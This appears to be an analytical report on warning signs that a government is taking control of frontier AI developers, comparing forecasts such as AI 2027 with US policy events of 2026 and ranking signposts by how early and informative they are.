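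Harris and Harris agree that officials would recognise the need for a project abruptly, but add that secure infrastructure takes years to build. If they are right on both points, a government in a hurry would have to take over existing data centres and build secure ones afterwards. Construction would then be a late sign, although it is normally one of the earliest signs of a planned project.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that by 21 May 2026 there had been no merger, no trillions from Congress and no Defense Production Act order for the government AI project Aschenbrenner predicted. Export controls had loosened, against his recommendation. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists the prediction as open because its deadline has not passed. The events of 2026 fit a sudden project less well than the gradual increase in control that Cheng and Katzke predicted,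 but they would look the same until just before a sudden project began.

#### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional account of one leading American developer, written as a forecast. Its order of events is unusually specific:

1. In late 2026 the Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with the company.
2. In January 2027 the company withholds a dangerous model from the public.
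3. In February China steals the weights, and the White House places military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.
4. In May the military contract requires clearances for everyone who works on the company's models.
5. In August officials plan to use the Defense Production Act, if necessary, to give rival companies' data centres to the leader.
6. In October, after a whistleblower's leak, a joint committee of officials and executives takes over management.

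In AI 2027, the White House considers replacing the leading company's chief executive in October but backs down when employees protest. The Defense Production Act no longer allows the seizures in the scenario's August plan, though priority orders for rivals' computing time could have a similar effect. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since stressed that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later, so the sequence of events is a fairer test of the scenario than the dates.

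#### The events so far

| Date | US event | Stage in The Cairo Review | Nearest event in *AI 2027* | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Reporting rule for large training runs | Visibility | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| July 2025 | Military contracts with four developers | Operational integration | Growing contracts, late 2026 | The department turned against Anthropic in February 2026 |
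| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos | Trigger | Withheld model, January 2027 | A safeguarded version went on public sale in June |
| June 2026 | Licence requirement for two models | Conditional permission | None | Lifted after 18 days |
| August 2026 | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | Visibility | Briefing of officials, February 2027 | None by early December |

Events did not follow the essay's stages in order. The military was already integrating frontier models when the government first set conditions on releasing one. Officials also dropped a compulsory form of visibility and returned to a voluntary one. The stages may still describe a general direction, since they can overlap. But an observer who waited for conditional permission before looking for operational integration would have started about a year late.

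*AI 2027* correctly placed contracts before the withheld model, but both came earlier than in the scenario. Getting the order of two events right is weak evidence of the scenario's accuracy, because a random guess would be right half the time. The scenario contains nothing like the dispute over military uses of Claude, in which the government tried to remove a leading developer from its systems.

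The largest gap in all three predictions is that they do not account for reversals. The Cairo Review essayist expected the June dispute to strengthen the case for more government power. By early December the government had added a voluntary review and a voluntary accord, but no published rule required its approval before a release. Three of the four US government measures in the table had a reversal within three years. An observer who assumed each new measure was permanent would have overestimated the chance of a lasting transfer of control.

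*Dawn of the “national security” tier of AI* is a short forum post written after the New York Times reported that the White House might vet models before release. It predicted that the most capable models would move to a separate tier run through partnerships between companies and the government. That partly matches June 2026, when Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for selected organisations, though Anthropic decided on that split itself.

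### Ranking the signposts

A simultaneous signpost becomes visible at about the time of the transfer. An uninformative one has an H/F close to 1. The table lists signposts roughly from most to least useful as warnings. A signpost's placing is firm if it follows from what the signpost is, fair if several cases support it, and weak if only one case or none does.

| Signpost | Placing | Warning after the reporting delay | How secure |
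|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance requests for a main research team | Early | About two months to a year, if officials wait for the clearances | Weak |
| A demand that every AI contract allow "any lawful use" | Early | Seven weeks in 2026 | Weak |
| Companies and universities stop publishing on one narrow subject together | Early | About five months in 1942 | Weak |
| A tender giving AI chips the highest priority rating | Early | Weeks or months | Weak |
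| A binding licence or approval rule for a model | Simultaneous | None for that decision | Firm |
| A rule barring staff by nationality | Simultaneous | None | Firm |
| A golden share | Simultaneous | None, unless the negotiations leak | Firm |
| Lost computing capacity in a company's financial filings | Late | None | Firm |
| Automated weapons factories | Late for control of models | None | Fair |
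| Voluntary testing before release | Uninformative | None | Fair |
| The value of a military contract | Uninformative | None | Fair |
| Passive government shareholdings | Uninformative | None | Fair |
| Fewer publications from companies alone | Uninformative | None | Fair |
| Emergency orders to keep old power plants open | Uninformative | None | Fair |

The evidence for placing any signpost early is weak, and the signposts that can be placed firmly come too late to warn anyone of the decision to transfer control. A nationality rule is a firm sign because imposing one is itself a transfer of control. Requests for security clearances come before such a rule, but no developer's main research team is known to have gone through this sequence. Their place at the top of the list is therefore inferred from the rule against requesting clearances for staff who have no classified work.

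Voluntary testing can precede a transfer of control and still be useless as a warning. Five companies had testing agreements with the Commerce Department by May 2026. In June the department issued a binding order against one of them but not the other four, so an observer could not have used the agreements to predict which company would receive one.

The designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk is harder to place. Officials had previously kept that label for foreign adversaries such as the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, according to BISI's *OpenAI-DoW Deal*, an analysis of OpenAI's military agreement. The label's H/F was unknown. It had never been used against an American company, so F seems to be almost zero, which would make H/F very large. But no transfer had ever followed it either, so H was just as unknown. About three months later, the Commerce Department took control of access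 to two Anthropic models, but it used a different law, so counting that as a hit would be generous.

Political calls for a takeover are also uninformative. A congressional commission cited by Hastings-Woodhouse called for a new Manhattan Project, and two years later there was still no public sign of one. The Cairo Review essay treats a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", as contingency planning. That seems right, since a sponsor risks little by drafting a bill and the draft commits nobody.

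Governments could also take ownership of AI companies without a political campaign for control. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues for nationalization if the companies fail commercially. The government would then take ownership through a rescue, without a security crisis first, and the early signs would be failed share sales and missed payments to cloud providers. Anthropic's November share sale makes this look distant for Anthropic, at least.

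### Different starting conditions

A signpost's false-alarm rate depends on what is normal in a country. Suppose that in the United States, a rule requiring companies to register models before release appeared before half of all transfers and in 5% of other years, so its H/F would be 10. In China, providers of public AI services that could influence opinion have had to register their algorithms since 2023. That rule is in force whether or not a transfer is coming, so H and F are both 1 and the rule doesn't change the odds of a transfer. The European Union falls between the two, because its AI Office has a statutory right to demand access to general-purpose models.

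The Cairo Review essay calls China's approach "state steering". The government has little need to seize developers because it can influence them through data rules, procurement, state-owned companies, planning and the supply of compute. Seizure could also weaken developers, which depend on skilled engineers, competition and commercial customers. A company that answered mainly to officials might lose its best researchers and fall behind.

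The triggers differ too. According to the essay, Beijing might take harder measures in five situations:

- a laboratory became indispensable but resisted guidance;
- a model caused a serious security or political incident;
- war or sanctions threatened the supply of compute;
- American companies crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on private firms with different priorities;
- Chinese developers moved too much of their computing abroad.

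Even then, the essayist expects officials to start with tighter licensing, compulsory access and control over compute, and to take formal ownership only as a last resort.

An observer of China should therefore look for departures from steering. If several competing developers stopped publishing open weights within a few weeks of one another, or moved their best researchers to one site, commercial motives would be a poor explanation. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China begins nationalizing AI research in mid-2026 and moves its researchers to a secure zone beside a nuclear power plant. By February 2027, the zone holds 40% of the country's AI compute. The Cairo Review essay, written around mid-2026, describes private firms still competing hard in several cities. It also reports no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in military work, though such work would be secret.

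Governments can also misread each other. According to the essay, Chinese analysts took the Anthropic dispute as proof that Washington will override private developers on security matters, while many American analysts regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalized. If either government wrongly concluded that the other had taken control of its AI developers, it might respond by taking control of its own.

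### Staged and hidden signs

In 1973, Egypt staged a false alarm, a military exercise that gave Israeli analysts an innocent explanation for the signs of attack. A government could similarly announce regular emergency drills at data centres, or give many AI researchers security clearances for an advisory reserve, so that the same steps would attract little attention when they mattered.

Officials can also exaggerate their control. Defense Secretary Hegseth posted that military contractors were barred from all business with Anthropic, but the ban turned out to have no legal basis. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that the post, taken literally, would have ended Anthropic's time as a frontier developer, because Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and at least two of these have military contracts. Observers who relied on the post instead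 of the legal order would have greatly overestimated the government's control.

A developer may publicise its closeness to the government to win contracts, or play it down to keep foreign customers. In *AI 2027*, the leading company says it is withholding a model because the model is dangerous, but it really wants to use the model for its own research. A real announcement of that kind could come from caution, official pressure or commercial strategy, and outsiders could not tell which from the wording alone.

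Governments can most easily hide their control of AI where the evidence is already secret. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post defending OpenAI's military agreement, concedes that government abuse is much harder to detect in classified settings. Its example is the NSA's overreach, which the public might never have learned of without the leaks by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. Model testing is also becoming more secret. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired, worried in June about the shift of testing from civilian bodies to security agencies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). He argued that such agencies can end up as both regulator and customer. The shift also leaves outsiders with less evidence, because they see fewer results from tests that intelligence agencies run.

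Even published signs can disappear. The Cairo Review essay reports that the Commerce Department took down a page announcing its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI shortly after posting it. An observer who checked a month later without a dated copy of the page might have concluded that nothing had been announced.

The signs that are hardest to fake or hide involve many people with different employers, such as the customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the changes happen inside one company, and the public first hears of its most advanced model from a whistleblower, eight months after military and intelligence staff joined its security team.
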